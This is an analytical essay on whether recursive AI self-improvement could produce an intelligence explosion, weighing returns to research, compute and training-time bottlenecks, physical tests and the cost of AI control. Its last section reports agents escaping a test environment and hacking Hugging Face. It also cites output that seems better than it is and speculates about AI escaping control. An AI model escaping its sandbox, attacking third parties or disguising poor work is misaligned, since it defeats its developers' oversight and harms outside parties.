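Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite result. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must be the best, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Eth and Davidson compare training an AI with training a person. By rough estimates, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10²⁶. If those estimates are right, AI could become at least a hundred times more efficient to train before it matched people. But Ord lists several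 reasons an explosion could stall early, including a shortage of training data on some subjects and a ceiling on what neural networks can do.

Takeoff can be fast even if *r* is below 1, because the initial pace matters too. Suppose full automation cuts the doubling time to one month. With *r* = 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and efficiency rises about thirtyfold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this roughly matches a year of recent progress, including gains from more and better chips. With *r* = 0.9 and a first doubling of three days, the first year contains about 30 doublings, or five years of progress at the recent rate. With *r* = 3 and a first doubling of one month, each doubling would be so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 81 days.

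### Estimating the returns to research

The definition of *r* doesn't depend on who does the research, so *r* can be estimated from the years when people did nearly all of it. The simplest method is to divide the doubling time of cumulative effort by the doubling time of efficiency. If cumulative effort doubles every year and efficiency doubles every six months, *r* is 2.

Eth and Davidson took most of their figures from the research group Epoch AI, which had used a more careful statistical version of this method.

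| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson estimated the last figure themselves and warn against relying on it. The typical class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year.

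Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant row. Its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best data don't exclude a value below 1. Epoch measured effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, so a student with one paper counted as much as a researcher with a career of leading work. It also measured how much compute developers needed to train an image recogniser to a given standard, whereas the loop depends partly on how much compute they need to run AI researchers. Eth and Davidson argue that training and running efficiency usually improve at similar rates. They also mention a preliminary Epoch analysis which suggested that *r* is at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

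They then adjusted the figures by judgement. Techniques applied after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, might double *r*, and counting new abilities as well as lower costs might double it again. This brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the improvement in software may have come from the extra experiments researchers could run. They therefore lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. It remains unclear whether AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two economic models to data from four leading AI developers, and the models gave very different answers.

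The final range covers the whole threshold table, from straight-line growth in the top row to runaway growth in the bottom one. The upward adjustments alone could multiply *r* by four, a bigger difference than the one between the ends of Epoch's range for image recognition. Someone could accept all the data, disagree about those adjustments, and reach the opposite conclusion. Eth and Davidson hesitated to give a probability, but put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people don't deliberately slow things down. That is a reasonable summary of what the estimates can support. They make a stronger case for the narrower claim that an explosion is plausible even without new chips.

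### Why runaway growth may be harder to reach

Ord accepts that AI might improve itself very quickly, but argues that models of this kind make infinite growth look too easy. They usually contain an equation of the form

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

where *A* is the AI's ability or efficiency. Ord calls the exponent *r*, but it is a different quantity from the returns to research. In the model above, *p* = 2 − 1/*r*, so returns of 0.5, 1 and 2 correspond to exponents of 0, 1 and 1.5. If *p* is even slightly above 1, *A* becomes infinite at a definite date. The equation leaves no room for growth that keeps speeding up but never runs away.

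Such growth is possible under other equations. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, for example, then *A* grows as a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Starting from 10, *A* passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it remains finite at every point in time. Ord suggests that this might happen in practice if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results. Individual output might then rise with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. He admits that the conditions are narrow, since a little duplicated work or a few harder problems would prevent such growth.

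Ord's main argument is that the equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately contributed to the next. In reality, an AI has to design something, and then someone or something has to train, build or install it before it can help with further research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*. He compares the cycle to microphone feedback, in which the volume climbs in steps because the sound takes time to travel from the speaker back to the microphone. If they were 30 metres apart, each step would last about a tenth of a second, whereas a step in AI research can last months.

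If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so *A* can't become infinite, however large the gains are. Runaway growth therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Trips of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, each half as long as the last, add up to 24 months. Trips of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on, each equal to 12 months divided by its place in the series, also shrink towards zero, but their total is unlimited, so even enormous gains can't produce runaway growth. Ord proves that runaway growth needs only that the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. The gains can therefore shrink with each trip, as long as their sum is still infinite.

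In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so they finish the second doubling in one year, the third in six months, and so on, and computer speed reaches infinity after four years. The weak point is the assumption that a new generation of chips could arrive in six months, then in three, and eventually in a week.

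Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the program around itself within seconds, but that program is a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Eth and Davidson had answered a similar objection about training time by arguing that better algorithms could make each training run shorter than the last. Ord agrees that this would help for a while, but expects training time to reach a minimum.

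He considers the following sequence plausible:

- **Human pace.** People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the familiar rate.
- **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and the growth rate climbs.
- **Machine pace.** Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
- **Levelling off.** AI approaches some upper limit, and progress slows.

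A floor on generation time prevents infinite growth, but takeoff can still be fast if the floor is short. With *r* = 2 and a first doubling of one month, the continuous equation reaches infinity after 3.4 months. If improvements instead take effect only at the end of each month, efficiency is about 7 times its starting level after three months, 140 times after five, and 750,000 times after seven. With a floor of six months, the same sort of growth would take years, and people would have time to examine each generation before the next one arrived. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, which few discussions of takeoff mention.

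He also shows why the early stages of an explosion are hard to recognise. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, an economist using the standard equation would conclude that growth was explosive. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, ability would never become infinite. A measured value of *r* below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion either, since returns could rise later. Measurements from one part of the curve are only modest evidence about the rest, unless we make a strong assumption about the shape of the whole curve.

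Some measures can reach infinity without an explosion. If an AI makes a mistake once every hundred hours, then once every thousand, then never, its time between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen from nearly 100% to 100%. Efficiency could also become infinite without an explosion. Ord notes that even with unlimited computing power, present training methods might not produce good results in subjects where answers can't be scored automatically. He describes models like Eth and Davidson's as models of a *labour* explosion, in which the number of workers multiplies but their intelligence need not rise. Yudkowsky's complaint still holds to that extent, because a model of smarter researchers making smarter researchers would need an agreed way to measure intelligence. Ord regards the labour models as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more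 intelligent.

### How strong the loop is now

Nine economists took a different approach in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in July 2026. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, summarise it in a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). They ask how strong the feedback from AI to AI research is, and whether it is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any such feedback, and others only to feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth or needs no people.

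Researchers study this question by splitting the feedback loop into separate effects and estimating each one. The effect they know least about is how much faster algorithms improve when models become more capable. Eth and Davidson's derivation assumes part of the answer by treating research effort as proportional to software efficiency. A model that runs at half the cost plausibly does twice as much research for the same money. It is much less clear how much a more capable model adds, because it may be far better at writing code but no better at choosing which experiment to run.

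Whitfill and Cunningham list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, such as a lack of data or computing power, or AI that gets better at research without getting better at much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft.

The futurist Ramez Naam reaches a firmer conclusion with the economists' model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Naam estimates from current data that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, the present one has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. On a simple reading, a 10% improvement in AI would speed up research enough to produce a further improvement of 1% or 2%, then one of a fraction of a percent,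 and so on, for a total of about 11% to 12.5%. Naam still expects AI to progress far faster than almost any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) sums up Naam's reasons. So far, AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Research has diminishing returns, so each increase in AI ability should speed up research by less than the last. Keeping up the pace will take exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion. They find that progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

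The points about research getting harder are weaker than they seem, because every row of the threshold table predicts that each unit of progress will take more effort than the last. With *r* = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% more effort than the one before, and growth still runs away once AI supplies the effort. Naam has to show that the required effort is rising faster than AI's own contribution will, which he tries to do by estimating the loop's strength. His argument therefore depends on that estimate, and the economists whose model he uses consider their own figures provisional.

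There is also reason to expect the loop to strengthen as AI takes over more of the work. While people still do part of the research, their speed limits overall progress. If AI did half of all research tasks instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. But Eth and Davidson point out that once AI handles 95% of the work, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 5% and give it twenty times as much attention as before. The loop could therefore be weak today and still become strong near full automation. A weak loop today is, however, evidence against an explosion while AI can manage only short tasks.

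The claim that nothing is accelerating may already be out of date. In November, METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress at Anthropic, though Smith cautions that this judgement relies on data outsiders can't see.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, argues that AI will soon advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel says AI improves this quickly wherever it can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research has many such checks. The most basic is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Others include how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and whether a model trained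 only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

One critic replied that defining a good measure is most of the work, because an AI can learn to score well on a poor one without getting better at anything else. She also accused Patel of hiding the difficulty by assuming that AI will produce its own training data. Patel answered with a study he had funded, which compared datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, which AI researchers do without expertise in other subjects.

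That answers the point about data better than the point about measures. Predicting text is easy to score, but the score is little evidence of whether a model can judge which research direction is worth a year of work. The comparison with mathematics also supports only half of Patel's conclusion. It is good evidence that AI could suddenly become an excellent researcher, which would bring full automation closer. It isn't evidence about *r*, because solving one mathematical problem doesn't double the number of mathematicians available for the next, and AI research may get harder at a quite different rate from mathematics. Patel forecasts that AI able to do this research well would compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year. The jump that comes with automation could be enough for that, even if the loop then slowed down.

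Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He doubts that the debate matters much in practice, because he thinks AI will look godlike by 2040 whether or not the explosion happens in 2027. But those thirteen years make a large difference to anyone who has to prepare for it.

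## Bottlenecks: compute, training time and physical tests

A developer may know how to train its next model and still have to wait three months for the training run to finish. Cleverer researchers would not remove this bottleneck. The models of self-improving software rely on a growing AI workforce to produce more and more research, so they fail if most of that workforce is waiting.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up part of a job. If *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets, then

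speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work in AI research by a factor of *s*. If *p* is 0.9, research as a whole goes 6.9 times faster when *s* is 20 and 9.9 times faster when *s* is 1,000. It can never go more than 10 times faster, because the remaining 10% of the work takes as long as before. If *p* is 0.99, the limit is 100. Two people who agree about how capable AI will be at research can therefore differ tenfold about the pace of research if they disagree about how much of the work AI will fail to speed up.

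### Working around the slow part

Amdahl's law assumes the job is fixed, but people rearrange work around whatever is scarce. A laboratory short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully, run them on smaller models, and stop unpromising ones early. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and laboratories respond by using 2% more of it per researcher, σ is 2.

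If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed pushes output towards a ceiling. In the standard formula, with equal weight on thinking and compute, unlimited thinking can then multiply the pace of research by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). If σ is 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Maximum pace with compute fixed |
|---|---|
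| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue against a software intelligence explosion. It cited an estimate of about 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would limit AI research to about six times its present pace. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply cognitive labour many thousandfold. He adds that the data cover increases in the number of workers, but not in their intelligence or speed. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster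 if every colleague were as good as the best one.

Long-run estimates of σ also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise its research in days or weeks. He also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, given everything a laboratory could do with unlimited expert attention. This is an intuition about the point in dispute, and he accepts that a sceptic could reject it. He gives most weight to the argument that some routes to better AI, such as building better tools around existing models, don't need compute-intensive experiments. Compute would block an explosion only if it held back every route.

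Davidson concludes that σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. His earlier model with Eth in effect assumed exactly 1, which he now thinks is a little high. The difference matters sooner than Forethought suggests. With 1,000 times as much cognitive labour, the formula gives a pace of about 10 times today's for σ = 0.83 and 32 times for σ = 1, whereas Forethought says the difference matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold within a year.

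### Computing power for experiments

Experiments already use most of the computing power that developers devote to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If each new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

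Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then estimated how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model uses raw computing power and gives σ = 2.58, which would mean researchers and compute can easily replace each other. Their second model instead uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives σ = −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

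Both results come from the same history. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not easily use more labor instead.

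Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that would make it nine times training compute, although the two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ. If the ratio changed over the years, it would affect σ, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

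The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough for improving algorithms. Davidson argues that they must be. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments those chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms kept improving. More efficient software also lets a lab run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

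Evidence about scale weakens this reply. Cunningham and colleagues cite work which found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. In the extreme case they describe, a better algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to exploit it. Software progress would then have looked smooth for ten years because compute was growing too, and it would stall if compute stopped growing. But they also suggest that the difference may reflect what companies chose to look for, since companies that expected to train ever larger models had good reason to look for algorithms that work at large scale and little reason to look for ones that work at small scale.

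AI might also save compute by thinking longer before each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, tested this with Anthropic's model Opus 5.0. The model's results were 1.38 times as compute-efficient when a special set-up made it reason more than its maximum setting does, but the total cost was 53% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18 times, so the extra reasoning may not have improved efficiency.

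*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues for collecting better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give different teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so a cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

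### Training time

Suppose a developer spends six months on research and then three months training a model based on the results. If AI makes the research 20 times faster, the cycle shrinks from nine months to 3.3, which is 2.7 times faster. Even instant research would make the cycle only three times faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs as the most significant slow process and reports that they can take three months or more. Human checks on each new model may add more time.

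Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can shorten training, but this involves a trade-off. If new algorithms make training four times as efficient, a developer can use the whole gain to train a better model in the same three months, or halve the training time and use the remaining factor of two to improve the model. If every generation brought a fourfold gain and the developer split it this way, training runs would last 90 days, then 45, then 22.5, and so on, for a total of less than 180 days. Training time would slow the explosion by halving the gain left for improving each model, but would not stop it. This assumes that fourfold gains arrive within ever shorter periods, and that very short runs are practical, which Ord doubts.

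Developers can also keep improving a finished model with further training and better tools. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way around long training runs, but say that nobody knows how much it can help. They have no direct evidence on how strongly training time limits progress.

### Tasks AI still does badly

Most of the slow tenth in the Amdahl example may consist of work that AI can't yet do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can perform. As AI takes over the others, the human researchers concentrate on what is left. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can then be at most

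(1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

times as productive as it would be with people alone. Here σ measures how well progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. If it is zero and people still do a tenth of the tasks, the ceiling is 10, as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 the ceiling is about 370, and at 0.83, the top of his range, it is about 760,000. He took the central value from an existing model of AI and the economy, so nobody has measured it for AI research.

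In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The compute needed to run it must also fall quickly enough, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. He expresses each condition as a rate of return that has to exceed 1. His estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both 95% intervals extend below 1. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations, and both exceeded 1 in 49%, though he says this figure is not the probability of an explosion. He therefore thinks the compute needed to run AI researchers is more likely to be a bottleneck than the tasks they can't do. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

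To estimate how quickly AI automates tasks, Tadepalli assumes that a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a skilled person, and that an AI can do every task below a certain length. Each doubling of that length then automates about 60% of the remaining work. Length is a questionable measure of difficulty for research judgement. An experienced scientist may see in five minutes that an idea is hopeless, while an AI that can program on its own for a week may still pursue it. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics often expected finding good ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two of the researchers said that AI can easily produce many ideas, and that the real difficulty is telling the good ones from the bad.

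This gap shows signs of closing. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. They think tasks that are hard to automate might not limit progress if automation advances quickly enough, but acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of a system. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's compute to zero, the run still needs half its original compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become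 at most twice as efficient.

### Chip manufacture

More chips would ease several of these bottlenecks, but increasing the supply takes a long time. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can use a software improvement immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. AI can help design chips faster, but faster design doesn't shorten the time needed to build a factory.

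The world's AI computing capacity is already growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate, developers would have roughly 11 times as much compute at the end of a two-year takeoff as at the start, but only about 22% more at the end of a two-month takeoff. Chip production can therefore sustain a takeoff that lasts years, but one that lasts weeks would have to run almost entirely on chips that exist when it begins.

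Existing chips might be enough to run many AI researchers, even if they are not enough for the researchers' experiments. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* expected the supply of chips to be the main limit on how many AIs the world could run. But Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI reaches expert level at research, one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. This assumes that each costs about as much to run as today's systems. The number of AI researchers could therefore jump long before new chip factories opened, but they would all need the same chips for their experiments.

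Growth in the chip stock also depends on money and on permission to build data centres. More capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which creates a second, slower feedback loop. But local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Physical tests

Outside computing, researchers often have to wait for physical processes to finish. In drug development, chemists need days or weeks to make a molecule, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. An AI may choose a better molecule, but a side effect that takes five years to develop will still take five years to appear. Physical tests can also slow the improvement of AI itself. Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, unlike in mathematics and programming, models may have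 to learn from slow and expensive feedback.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic about technology in general. Labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in American data, so its model gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3:

research effort = (cognitive labour)^0.7 × (physical inputs)^0.3

This formula has an elasticity of 1 and therefore no ceiling. A thousandfold increase in cognitive labour, with the same laboratories and equipment, multiplies research effort by about 126, whereas Amdahl's law with *p* = 0.7 caps the multiple at 3.3. The 70% figure is compatible with both because it describes how researchers divide their budget today, not how well they could replace laboratory work with thought. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a fixed lag of a few years between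 research and its results would delay a burst of new technology but not cancel it. Such a lag would still rule out a takeoff in weeks by any measure based on physical technology.

The most detailed case for physical limits comes from a researcher at the drug company Pfizer. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines intelligence narrowly as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test, given the same knowledge and computing budget. In his model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction *q* of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that the next test succeeds is

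β + (1 − β)*q*

A more intelligent agent therefore reaches its next success faster than a less intelligent one by a factor of

*M* = (β_high + (1 − β_high)*q*) / (β_low + (1 − β_low)*q*)

For an ordinary agent with β = 0.1 and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9, *M* is only 1.7 if half the hypotheses are good, since even a careless choice often works. If one in twenty is good, *M* rises to 6.2. As the share of good hypotheses approaches zero, *M* approaches its upper limit of β_high/β_low, which is 9.

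Luuk then simulated agents that had to make a series of discoveries, some of which depended on earlier ones. The table gives the average time they took to finish.

| Setting | Time per test | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts already known, no useless hypotheses added | 1 | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Most facts already known, three useless hypotheses for each real one | 1 | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
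| Digital work, few facts known, nine useless for each real one | 1 | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Physical work, few facts known, nine useless for each real one | 100 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |

Luuk concludes that this poses a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff through new physical technology. If the remaining problems are easy, superintelligence has little advantage over ordinary researchers. If they are hard, its advantage is large, but it still has to run the essential tests, and each physical test takes time. Between the first two rows, the speed-up rises from 1.8 to 7.5, almost entirely because the ordinary agent gets slower. In the last row, if each test took 100 days, superintelligence would cut the work from 24 years to 2.7. That is a large gain, but still far too slow for the takeoff in days or weeks that he is arguing against. It is quite compatible with a takeoff over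 a few years.

Since β can't exceed 1, the ceiling on the speed-up depends almost entirely on the number assigned to the ordinary agent, and Luuk chose 0.1 without measuring anyone. If he had chosen 0.009, the ceiling would be 100 and the simulated speed-up in physical work would be 55. In the model, a brilliant agent also can't design a quicker test or settle ten questions with one experiment. Luuk replies that researchers have to validate a new method before they can trust it, which also takes time. But he concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that his simulation leaves this out.

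Running many tests at once would also help, but he answers that it lets researchers examine more hypotheses without making any single test shorter, and that some tests can't begin until others have finished. He is right, and this suggests measuring the limit by the longest chain of tests that each depend on the one before, rather than by the total number of tests. With enough laboratories, the minimum time is the time that chain takes. Five successive three-month tests take 15 months, however many others run alongside them.

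Luuk makes an exception for purely digital work, where a problem can be hard even though each test is quick. In the third row of the table, the superintelligent agent finishes in 10.5 units of time, so if a test takes an hour, the work takes less than a day. He accepts that takeoff through such work could be fast unless deliberate delays, such as a requirement for independent approval, slow it down.

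Much AI research falls under this exception. A change to a program may take minutes to test, and an AI can try thousands of such changes without physical experiments. But testing whether a new training method still works in the largest models can take months and many chips. How far Luuk's dilemma applies to self-improving AI therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ on this question.

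## How the difficulty of controlling AI affects speed

A developer with enough chips for every experiment may still limit how fast its AI systems do research, because it needs time to check that they are doing what it asked. Control can therefore become a bottleneck, though developers can choose to ignore it, unlike a shortage of chips. Good control can also speed up research by letting developers hand over more of it to AI.

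### What control costs

Developers give up time, money and capability to keep their AI under control. Staff spend hours reviewing the AI's work, tests delay each new model, and an AI with restricted access to tools and data gets less done. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation that can block the model from internal use.

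Suppose a tenth of the work in AI research is review that people must do at human pace. By Amdahl's law, research can then go at most 10 times faster, and it goes 6.9 times faster if AI does everything else at 20 times human pace. Making the AI five times faster raises this only to 9.2, whereas letting the original AI do half of the review raises it to 10.3. Once AI is fast, reducing the human review needed to control it can therefore speed up research more than improving the AI.

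The limit of 10 assumes a fixed number of reviewers. With ten times as many, it would rise to 100, if enough qualified people exist and can work in parallel. AI could also do some of the reviewing. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that using a separate copy of the AI as a reviewer helps but has systematic limitations. If the copies share the same blind spots, adding more of them may not catch the errors that one missed.

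Control can slow research or speed it up, depending on what the developer would do without it. A developer that doesn't trust its AI might have people do half of the research, which would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2. If a new control method let it hand over everything except the reviews in the example above, the limit would rise to a factor of 10. A developer that already trusted its AI with everything would slow down if it adopted the same method.

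Blind trust in AI can also slow development, because an accident can stop the work. In 2026, agents that OpenAI had created broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. Some work stopped for longer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company had not yet said when it would resume its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

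Two-week pauses would barely slow a careless developer. Suppose it does no reviews and runs its research at 20 times human pace, but an accident pauses the work after every ten months on average. With two-week pauses, its average pace is still about 19 times human pace. The pauses would have to last 19 months on average to slow it to 6.9 times human pace, which is the pace of the developer that reviews everything.

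Corrupted research could delay progress more than failures people notice, because nobody knows when to stop and repair it. Redwood Research's essay describes AI output that is getting better at seeming good faster than it is actually improving, especially on tasks that are hard to check. It gives a first-hand account of often thinking a project was going well and later discovering that the AI had been much less useful than it seemed. If 5% of results contain unnoticed errors and a project relies on 20 earlier results, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%.

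### Four cases

The effect of control on takeoff speed depends on how hard AI is to control and on whether developers are bound to meet some standard of control before they go ahead. The standard may come from the law, a developer's own policy or its customers. Unbound developers go ahead whether or not they meet such a standard. The table covers the case where takeoff would be fast if control were not an issue.

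| Control | Developers | Speed of takeoff | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Bound | Fast | Cheap methods keep working on much stronger AI |
| Easy | Not bound | Fast | Developers use the cheap methods anyway, or do without them and avoid serious accidents |
| Hard | Bound | Slow: control research and human review set the pace | All the leading developers are bound, and remain so under pressure |
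| Hard | Not bound | Fast, unless an accident or corrupted research stops it | Uncontrolled AI does useful research and goes on improving AI |

Binding developers to a control standard affects takeoff speed a lot if AI is hard to control, but little if it is easy, because meeting the standard would then barely slow them down. Even if control is hard, a single unbound developer near the front could make takeoff fast while all the others wait. The case for a slow takeoff therefore needs the strongest assumption about developers' behavior, which is that none near the front will go ahead without meeting the standard.

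An accident would not necessarily prevent a fast takeoff. People can stop an AI that has done something alarming only if they can still switch it off. An AI that had escaped their control could keep improving without any reviews.

Making AI easier to control speeds up developers that must run safety checks, but it can slow down developers that are free to skip them. A developer with that freedom will probably skip the checks if they would cut its pace by 90%. If a better method cuts its pace by only 30%, the developer may adopt it to reduce accidents, which slows its research. If the slowdown later falls to 5%, its research speeds up again. Better control methods could therefore first slow takeoff and then speed it up, even if they improve steadily.

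Today's developers are partly bound by their own safety commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The Critical rule matters more for takeoff because a company can use AI to improve AI without releasing it.

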